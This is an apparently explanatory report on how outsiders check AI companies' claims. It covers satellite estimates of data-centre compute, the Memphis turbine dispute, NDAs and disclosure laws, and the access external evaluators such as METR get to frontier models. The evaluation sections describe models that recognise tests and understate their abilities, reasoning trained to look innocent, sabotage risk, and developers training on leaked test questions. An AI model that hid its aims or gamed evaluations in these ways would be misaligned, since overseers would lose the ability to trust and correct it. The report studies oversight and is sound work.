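Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building at OpenAI's Abilene site, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147 megawatts. At 2.5 kilowatts per chip, that is about 59,000 chips per building. The table shows how the range of possible chip counts widens if the power per chip could be anywhere from 2 to 3 kilowatts, and then if the outsider has only one power estimate, which could be wrong by a factor of 1.4.

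| What the outsider has | Site power | Power per chip | Chips in one building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates, treated as exact | 147 MW | 2.5 kW | 59,000 |
| Six power estimates that disagree | 139–190 MW | 2.5 kW | 56,000–76,000 |
| The same six, and an uncertain chip type | 139–190 MW | 2–3 kW | 46,000–95,000 |
| One power estimate, and an uncertain chip type | 105–206 MW | 2–3 kW | 35,000–103,000 |

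In the last row, the highest figure is almost three times the lowest. The true number is more likely to be somewhere in the middle, because it would reach either end only if both errors went in the same direction. But every row is based on the assumption that the building is full of working chips, which nobody can see from above. An estimate this rough could expose a company that claimed 200,000 chips in one building, but not one that claimed 80,000 and had 60,000.

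Estimating a site's computing capacity adds another source of error, because newer chips do far more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance. When it doesn't know which chips a site has, it infers them from what the owner had recently bought. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives that site 237 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, as of September 2026. By late 2028 it projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents. Power would rise by two-thirds while computing capacity more than quadrupled, so a wrong guess about the chips could distort the capacity estimate more than miscounting a row of fans would.

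Analysts who use satellite images sometimes reach different answers. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, points out that Epoch AI found Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach 1 gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists, says that SemiAnalysis sells its estimates to companies and doesn't publish its model. Outsiders can read how Epoch AI does its calculations, but the Federation notes that Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to interpret the images.

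### The Memphis turbines

An ordinary photograph shows that a machine is there, and a thermal image can show whether it is running. In Memphis, thermal images contradicted what officials had told the public.

xAI opened its Colossus data centre in South Memphis in June 2024, before the local utility could supply all the power it wanted. The company brought in 35 gas turbines without air permits, according to Gas Outlook, and in January 2025 it applied for permits for 15 that it said would be permanent. Local officials said that only 15 were running. HackSignal's *Environmental Group Exposes xAI's Hidden Pollution* traces this to the mayor, Paul Young, who was repeating what xAI had said.

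In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit legal group that opposed the turbines, commissioned a flight over the site with a thermal camera. The images showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat. Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) contrasted this with the officials' statements.

SELC hired the plane and had an interest in the result, but a turbine in storage would not be hot. The thermal images are therefore strong evidence that the official account was wrong on the day of the flight. They can't show how many turbines ran on other days or how much pollution reached the people living nearby.

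In *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) argued that the datacenter had so many turbines that it required a "major source permit", which xAI did not have. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines. SELC had wanted the department to act against the others. "That never happened," Patrick Anderson, an SELC lawyer, said in Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*.

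By then xAI was also building a power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2. Floodlight, a news organisation, flew a thermal drone there in late January 2026 and filmed turbines running without a permit. Nearly two weeks earlier, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeated that operators need a state permit first, according to Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules*. Floodlight counted more than a dozen such turbines, and Mississippi's regulators did not enforce the rule, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Unpermitted Turbines Fueling AI Data Centers and Polluting Communities*. (The foundation funds both Floodlight and SELC.)

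The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave xAI notice in February 2026 and later sued over 27 turbines, with SELC and the environmental law group Earthjustice as its lawyers. A month after suing, it asked the court for an emergency order to stop the pollution. The NAACP said xAI had responded to the lawsuit by adding more turbines, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*.

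The US Department of Justice then tried to end the case. In October, Judge Debra Brown let the department join the lawsuit but rejected its claim that it could dismiss the suit on its own authority (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department had this power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

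On 30 October, Brown refused xAI's request to throw out the case. She ruled that the NAACP had the right to sue and that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-pollution plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). To try to pause the suit, xAI had also told a federal appeals court that the US military relies on its Grok model for targeting. Brown's decision does not settle whether xAI broke the law.

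The thermal images in Memphis took one flight to obtain, but they did not lead any regulator to act. In Mississippi, private groups went to court because regulators had not acted, and their case was still at an early stage nine months after the drone flight.

### Is it legal to photograph a plant from the air?

Two American court cases, both about chemical plants, seem to give opposite answers.

In 1969, an unidentified client hired two photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, to take aerial pictures of a DuPont plant under construction in Beaumont, Texas. DuPont planned to make methanol there by a secret process. The building had no roof yet, so an expert could have worked out parts of the process from the air. The Christophers took 16 photographs, delivered them, and refused to name the client. When DuPont sued, they argued that they had flown in public airspace, had not trespassed, and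 had broken no promise.

In *E. I. du Pont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970), the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court ruled against photographers who had taken aerial pictures of an unfinished DuPont plant. The opinion, which WIPO publishes, holds that a way of learning a trade secret can be improper even if it involves no other wrong. A rival may not avoid the work of discovering a process by photographing one that its owner is taking reasonable steps to hide. The court said that putting a roof over the plant would have been an "enormous expense to prevent nothing more than a school boy's trick". The appeal came early in the case, so the court decided only that DuPont had a valid claim, not whether it should win.

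*Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986) began when Dow refused to let the EPA make a second inspection of its 2,000-acre plant in Midland, Michigan. Without seeking a warrant, the agency hired a commercial photographer, who photographed the plant from altitudes of 1,200 to 12,000 feet. Dow argued that this was an illegal search. The US Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act authorized the EPA to take the photographs, and that photographing the open parts of an industrial site from public airspace is not a search under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the government.

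The cases had different outcomes because DuPont's was about taking a competitor's secret for commercial use, while Dow's was about whether a regulator needed a warrant to look. The Supreme Court stressed that the government wanted the photographs to regulate Dow, not to compete with it. It added that trade secret law can forbid only photography intended to exploit the secrets it reveals, and that a mapmaker or an airline passenger may take pictures freely. Another court might not treat that comment as a rule, since the case was about the government's powers, but it fits the reasoning in the DuPont case.

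Epoch AI can probably count the fans at a data centre and publish an estimate, but a rival that photographed a half-built server hall to copy its layout could face legal trouble. The risk for a firm that sells detailed images to an operator's competitors is somewhere between the two. The operator of a completed data centre has a weaker claim than DuPont had with its open plant, because the building has a roof and much of the equipment outside comes from ordinary suppliers.

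The Supreme Court also said in 1986 that the government might need a warrant to use highly sophisticated equipment that the public can't generally get, such as satellites. Epoch AI now buys some satellite images commercially and gets others for free, so satellites are no longer as good an example. The Court's caveat would not have applied to SELC's flight, because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government and SELC is a private group.

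### Agreements that keep local records closed

Outsiders can photograph a site without help from local officials, but they often need the officials' records to learn who is building it and how much water and power it will use. Many companies ask officials to keep these details secret.

In *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, Kainz (2025) reported for NBC News on more than 30 proposed data centres in 14 states. In most cases, local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. Five elected officials, each from a different county, said the agreements prevented them from informing their constituents.

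Landowners received similar requests. In Mason County, Kentucky, a man offered Timothy Grosser and his son $10 million for their 250-acre farm but would not identify himself or the buyer. He asked Grosser to sign an NDA in exchange for limited information about the project. Grosser refused, but 18 of the 20 landowners approached in the county signed contracts to sell. A resident and NBC News then requested the county's records, and the county denied both requests, citing a Kentucky law that protects businesses still looking for a location.

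The project's size became public anyway through the records of a local power cooperative, which mentioned a new customer that wanted "2.2 gigawatt data center load" by 2031. At 2.5 kilowatts per chip, that would power almost 900,000 chips. Utility filings can be hard to keep quiet because someone has to build and pay for the power lines.

NDAs can also cover officials without their knowledge. Matt Heinz, a supervisor in Pima County, Arizona, told NBC News that he learned he was covered by one only when a developer's spokesperson accused him of breaking it. A county memo, obtained through a records request, identified the company behind the project as AWS. After the dispute, the supervisors voted to end such agreements 90 days before any county vote on a project.

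Reporters found that elected officials in Louisiana had signed at least 54 NDAs since early 2024, for data centres and other projects, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). At a public meeting in the town of Boyce, officials and the developer, Applied Digital, said an environmental study had found negligible effects. They would not release the study, so residents could not check the claim.

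Developers have reasons for secrecy. Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, said his main reason was securities law. A new campus can affect a company's share price, and an NDA helps keep officials from unknowingly breaking insider-trading rules. Neila Wilson, who runs data-centre engineering at Visa, told an industry event covered by Bisnow that land prices rise sharply once sellers know who is buying. Other companies don't want competitors to learn their plans.

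All these reasons are strongest before the developer buys the land and announces the project. They do little to justify hiding a running data centre's water use, or the environmental study for a project that is already public. West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, attracted a $10 billion data centre without NDAs and put the water, power and land agreements on its website. Microsoft said in 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments, according to Tom's Guide's *States are starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers*.

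Secrecy can also weaken the permit evidence that Epoch AI relies on. According to Quartz (2026), a front company applied for permits for a Google project in Arkansas, and Google's name did not appear in the public filings. A researcher could still have read about the equipment but would not have known whose it was.

Disputes over whether a utility bill can be a trade secret predate the current data-centre building boom. In 2021, *The Oregonian* newspaper asked the city of The Dalles, Oregon, how much water Google's data centres there used. The city treated the figure as Google's trade secret and sued the newspaper to avoid releasing it. In December 2022 the city gave up and released the records, which showed that Google had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. A rival could perhaps have used the total to estimate the site's cooling needs, but it could also have estimated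 them from the cooling equipment.

### New rules on disclosure

*Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reports that by the end of July 2026, states had adopted 47 data-centre bills or resolutions from their latest sessions, twelve of which involved collecting data or ordering a study. Congress had passed no data-centre measures by then.

Some of the new measures target NDAs. In August 2026, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, barred state agencies under his control from signing them with data-centre developers. Delaware's legislature had passed a ban in June that also covered counties and cities, but only for data centres able to use 100 megawatts or more. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in July, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026). Similar bills failed or stalled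 in nine other states.

An earlier version of Florida's data-centre law had a section on NDAs, which lawmakers later dropped. According to WUSF's *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers* (2026), the law that Governor Ron DeSantis signed in May lets cities and counties sign NDAs but requires public disclosure of development agreements after 12 months. Such a delay protects a land purchase but doesn't help residents who want to object before construction starts.

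A 2026 Nebraska law requires data centres to report their energy and water use every year to a state department and a legislative committee, according to NCEL (2026), a group that works with state legislators on the environment. New Jersey's governor vetoed a reporting bill in 2025, as McWard (2026) told Vermont lawmakers.

These reports could be more useful for checking company claims than a ban on NDAs. A yearly electricity total shows how much power a site used, while its fans and generators show only how much it could use. But the figures have to be public and refer to a single site. Under one bill in Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting*, operators would report every month, but the state would publish only anonymous, combined figures. That would help the state plan its power grid, but it would not let anyone check a particular company's claim.

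### What stays out of sight

Even with perfect figures for a site's power and chips, an outsider could not always tell who uses the site. Agreements to rent compute are often secret, and Epoch AI sometimes can't tell who the user is or how much of a site they use. It lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site, but marks this as "speculative".

It is even harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing, because the same fans run for any workload. An estimate of a developer's total compute can set an upper limit on what it could have trained, but finding out what it did train would take records from inside the company or technical checks on the chips themselves.

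Safety claims are further out of reach, because no photograph of a building can show how a model did in its tests.

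## How much do outside evaluators get to see?

Evaluators can test a model's behavior remotely, without visiting the site where it runs. But they need the company's permission to use the model before release, examine its internals, read the records behind a safety claim, or question staff. Companies grant only some of these permissions. A verdict of "low risk" from someone who spent ten days sending the model questions is weaker evidence than the same verdict from someone who also read the training records.

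### Asking the model questions

An evaluator with an ordinary customer's account can see whether a model refuses obviously dangerous requests, and can't leak anything a rival couldn't learn by opening its own account. But safeguards may hide the model's abilities, and Charnock and colleagues point out that limits on the number of requests can leave too few answers for reliable statistics. The model is also already public by the time the evaluator finds a danger.

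A company can instead let the evaluator use the model through an API before release, sometimes with the safeguards off. This is still black-box access: the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs but can't see what happens inside the model. News of the model could leak, and anyone who stole the evaluator's key could misuse a model without safeguards. Evaluators also often have little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

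Black-box tests are poor at finding rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation out of every 10,000. An evaluator who runs 1,000 conversations has less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing it even once:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.095

Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 conversations. A product that handles ten million conversations a day would produce about a thousand harmful ones in that time. A skilled tester can improve the odds by choosing conversations likely to provoke the behaviour, but has to guess which ones those are.

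Showing that a model can do something is also much easier than showing that it can't. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find the limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on its earlier work and a little extra information from Anthropic. So when a company says its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, black-box tests may find no evidence against the claim and still not confirm it.

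### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Customers may see only a summary. An evaluator who can read the original has a better chance of telling a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing or holding back. Sharing the original is riskier for the company than sharing a summary, because a rival that obtained it could use it to train its own model.

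The reasoning may also show that a model suspects it is being tested. That makes good behaviour in the test less reassuring, because the model may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that a model that can tell it is being tested may understate its harmful abilities. Their research priorities include tests that still work on such a model and secure access for independent evaluators.

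Written reasoning can mislead, too. A model might pursue a bad aim without writing anything about it. If its developer has trained it to produce reasoning that looks innocent, that reasoning is poor evidence of its aims. An evaluator can't detect such training from the reasoning alone, and would have to ask the developer or see its records.

### Keeping the test secret from the company

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. When they test a model through an API, the questions go to the company's computers, where the company can record them. It could then train its next model on them, either deliberately or because the records end up in the training data. That model would then do well on the test without being any safer.

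Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne called this a problem of "mutual privacy" in a 2025 paper, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems*. The developer wants to protect its model, and the evaluator needs to protect its test. They argued that existing methods of giving access offer both sides too little protection, particularly the evaluator.

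Closer access can make the problem worse, because when evaluators use a developer's computers, the developer may be able to see every test they write. Evaluators could write new questions for each model, but that takes time they may not have and makes results harder to compare across models.

### Looking inside the model

White-box access lets an evaluator examine or alter the model itself. In 2024, Stephen Casper and co-authors argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only ask the model questions may find failures but will struggle to explain them. With white-box access, a tester can use gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output, to search for a prompt that defeats the safeguards rather than guessing. A tester can also briefly train the model further on a dangerous task. If the model quickly becomes good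 at the task, it probably had the ability already.

Some companies might prefer a compromise called grey-box access, which exposes only part of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. An evaluator can use those probabilities to calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is, without waiting for it to appear among thousands of others. But Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities can also reveal features of the model's design, including its size.

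Full white-box access could let someone steal the weights or learn how to get around the safeguards. Casper's paper proposes technical, physical and legal protections, an idea that Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, also take up. An evaluator could run many white-box tests through a special API while the weights stay on the company's machines.

Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators more access when the stakes are higher. They think black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access and comprehensive information would suit a model with a sudden jump in ability, or one whose release depends on the evaluation results. This seems sensible, but the company is usually the first to know whether an update is minor.

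Even an evaluator with full access to a model can't tell from its weights whether customers will get the same version, what the company left out of its safety report, or how it decided to release the model.

### Documents and interviews

Casper and his co-authors also wanted auditors to have information about how a company built and deployed its model. METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report shows how much this information can add. In the report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe.

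The appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what Anthropic shared with METR. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the risk report with its planned redactions marked, so the team could read what the public would not. METR also received an internal critique of the report, sample data from earlier alignment tests (which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends), and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of the company's danger thresholds.

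METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. Another was that METR's access was good enough to get the best performance out of the model. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic posted a call for volunteers and let METR contact the volunteers and other staff privately.

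Interviewing employees who haven't seen a company's official answers is a good way to detect false ones, because the employees can't simply repeat them. But METR had managed to interview only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is mildly reassuring at best, since one employee can know only part of what a company does.

METR accomplished more with written questions. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A black-box test would probably have missed this. The mistake seems to have been honest, so a company's account can be wrong even when nobody is trying to deceive.

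METR couldn't directly check one of Anthropic's estimates, which compared the computing power behind different models. It would presumably have needed the underlying training records to do so. Reviewers who read only what a company gives them can spot contradictions, but they may not notice that a document is missing.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant and nine minor. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much Anthropic fixed. Still, without those counts, readers would have had little idea how much the reviewers had objected to.

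METR later reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). This time METR (2026) published both its original review and the updated one, and recommended the original, in which it judged the report as first received.

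### Ten days before a release

Evaluations before a product launch are usually quicker. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access and could see the model's reasoning. Anthropic also supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee.

METR based its assessment mainly on this information from Anthropic and on background from its own earlier work, supplemented by a few of its own tests of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that "external testing" by METR "produced findings consistent with" Anthropic's own assessment. That is accurate but incomplete, and readers could easily think that METR had reached its view independently. The agreement is weaker evidence because METR relied heavily on Anthropic's own scores.

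METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, also over ten business days. It wrote that it had not tried to verify whether Anthropic was complying with its policy thresholds or whether the model had particular alignment properties.

METR was willing to say more when it had much deeper access. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its own report and extensive internal data. METR judged in November that models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. The question in November was different from the one about Opus 5.5, so this isn't a direct comparison, but ten days of sending prompts probably couldn't have supported the same judgement.

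In its summary for Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) published observations from 23 September, based on API access and some company information, and referred readers to its later assessment for a broader view.

### Four companies at once

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models for its Frontier Risk Report, which assessed the companies' internal use of AI rather than a single model before its launch. METR could read the models' original written reasoning. It also received nonpublic information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.

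METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an assessment covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which nonpublic details METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. As a courtesy, the companies received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. They had no right to approve the text, although some earlier agreements had required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval.

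METR also let companies leave the project silently at any point before they approved the use of their nonpublic information. This made it safer for a company to join, but it limits what readers can conclude. If a fifth company had taken part, disliked what METR was finding and withdrawn, the public report would look the same. The report covers only the companies that were willing to stay, which may be the ones with the least to hide.

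A company could also redact or anonymise its own information. METR noted this publicly only if it thought the omission was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgement was subjective.

### Working inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access close to that of its staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give a team of them ongoing access. Later that month, the company chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such evaluators could watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and speak directly to employees.

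Embedded access is the first kind that could test many claims about a company's conduct. Suppose a company says it stopped a training run because of a safety problem. An embedded evaluator might check the logs to find out when the run stopped and ask the engineers why, while an evaluator with only API access could not tell that the run had existed.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access". The team has six members, and Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to the Japanese journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026). In an earlier, shorter exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems to look for weaknesses, according to METR.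 Someone at Anthropic had suggested it.

"Employee-like" access could mean less at another company. OpenAI reportedly hid its o1 project from staff who weren't working on it, so an evaluator there with an ordinary employee's access might have missed the project that mattered most. An embedded team also can't hear conversations held without them, and six people can't follow everything that happens at a large developer.

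Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the evaluators can publish their conclusions about Claude's safety without a company veto. But Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). So Anthropic can't stop METR from saying that a risk is high, but it may be able to remove some of the reasons METR gives.

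These terms also do not cover everything METR writes about Anthropic. Anthropic held a veto over another METR review, dated 20 October, five days after the announcement. Readers need to check the terms of each review, even when the evaluator and company are the same.

### The argument over who controls the text

Embedded evaluators can leak more than other evaluators because they learn what employees know. Companies fear that these evaluators will take that knowledge to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). In talks that autumn, the companies and evaluators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

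Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once seems reasonable, since it limits how quickly knowledge can spread and leaves them free to investigate. Constant observation is more troubling, because an employee may not tell an evaluator about a problem with a colleague beside them, and the company would see which records interested the evaluator.

The companies also wanted significant control over what evaluators published, two people told Reuters. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Both companies kept seeking strict control until at least 5 October, though one of the sources thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

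*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes replies from both companies. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. With newer firms, it keeps a right to review and approve reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

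Anthropic's reason for supervising new firms has some merit, because an inexperienced evaluator could misread a test or accidentally publish a dangerous detail. But a right to correct errors and remove secrets would address both problems without requiring the company to approve the conclusions.

The table sets out the terms of four of METR's arrangements.

| Arrangement | What METR saw | Time | What the company could do to the text |
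|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, 2025 | Unredacted drafts, internal data, written answers, one interview | About ten weeks | Review it before publication under an NDA; Anthropic asked for no changes |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Internal models with full reasoning, nonpublic information from four companies | A four-week window | Redact its own information or leave silently, but not approve the public report |
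| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | API with visible reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview | Ten business days of testing | Review and edit METR's summary, with METR signing off on the final version |
| Embedded team, from October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, close to staff access | Ongoing | Redact certain sensitive findings, but not veto conclusions |

Much depends on how a company uses its right to review or edit an evaluator's report, although a right to edit sounds worse. In 2025, METR understood informally that Anthropic's review was meant to catch leaks of confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could edit the text, and readers see only the version that both sides accepted. METR also disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)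 that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Other companies and governments

Anthropic appears often here partly because it has let METR publish detailed accounts of their work together. OpenAI completed a similar list of assumptions when METR evaluated GPT-5, and OpenAI also plans to let outside groups test models during training. Those tests could reveal problems that later training hides, but they wouldn't give evaluators an employee's access to records and meetings.

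Google and Meta took part in the Frontier Risk Report on the same general terms as Anthropic and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese developers were not in it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed, commits companies to working with outside auditors or evaluators, but that commitment alone gives little indication of how much these outsiders will see.

Unlike private evaluators, government institutes don't need to sell their services to AI companies, and they may be better placed to handle information about weapons or cyberattacks. But they too can have only a few days to test a model, as the UK institute did with Sonnet 4.5.

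The public may know even less about a government's tests than about a private evaluator's. The Trump administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The administration had reached an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Some secrecy makes sense if publishing the tests would help companies train for them, but the administration could still disclose how the framework works.

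### How sure can an evaluator be?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the company as a whole, including its computers, security and decision-making. Three of the paper's authors work at METR.

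In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for the most capable AI in general. They wanted the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, with auditors getting more nonpublic information and relying less on company statements. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it in any way that mattered. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

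Embedding probably brings evaluators closer to AAL-2, since they can compare what managers say with the records. It doesn't get them to AAL-4, the highest level, where an auditor would have to rule out a second set of records or an experiment run on computers the evaluators don't know about. A determined company could still do either, though it would be difficult to hide from many employees.

The proposal also includes expiry conditions for audits, because a conclusion can become misleading within days if a company changes the model or the software around it. Pre-release tests are especially prone to this problem, since a careful evaluation of one version may be of little use in judging the version customers are using a month later.

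Better access won't help much if a company's claims are too vague to test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark might only show that the model learned to do well on such benchmarks. An evaluator could check a claim like "We stopped training on 3 August" against logs, but to check "Our model is safe" they would first have to decide what counts as safe, and two competent evaluators could disagree about that.

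Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported similar doubts about the state of the science. Hugging Face, an AI company, was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

### Are the evaluators independent?

METR evaluated Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 without pay, so it had no fee to lose if Anthropic disliked the results, but it could still lose its access. METR acknowledged in the Frontier Risk Report that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the report. This reliance was one reason METR allowed silent exits. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions.

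METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the four companies. The first practice is ordinary good editing, but the second is harder to justify, because a customer or regulator might want to know which company had the best safeguards. METR stood by its conclusions but said that future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

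Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

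The point about authority is the strongest. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors because it dislikes their findings. Anthropic could end METR's access, though it would get bad publicity after promising that access so openly. The social ties matter too, but they don't make METR useless. METR told the public that Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold, which a captured evaluator would have had good reason to leave out.

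Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism. The movement tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members worry about catastrophes from AI. Someone who thinks the movement exaggerates the danger might expect such evaluators to be too harsh, whereas Gyges fears they will be too gentle. Both concerns would be easier to settle if evaluators with different backgrounds could repeat the same tests.

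Accenture has a more familiar conflict, because Anthropic is paying it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better. It has also said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture may be too large to depend on one customer, but it also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their confidence in the technology.

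Even unpaid evaluators can rely on money from the industry. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* says these were unrestricted donations from the employees' personal wealth, that the companies themselves gave no money, and that Transluce accepts no funding that would give a donor editorial control. But losing donors who provide 38% of its revenue would hurt Transluce financially. Transluce publishes the figures, so readers can take them into account.

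Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose such relationships and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard terms for audits, so that a company can't shop around for the most agreeable auditor. These terms would also reduce the dependence on goodwill that METR describes, because evaluators would no longer have to bargain over silent exits and redactions each time. However, the waiting periods would shrink the supply of qualified auditors, which Brundage and colleagues want to grow quickly.

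## What can the public check when a company redacts an evaluator's report?

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. After eleven weeks with the company's internal data, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders can still test some of METR's conclusions but must take others on trust.

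### What METR saw at Anthropic

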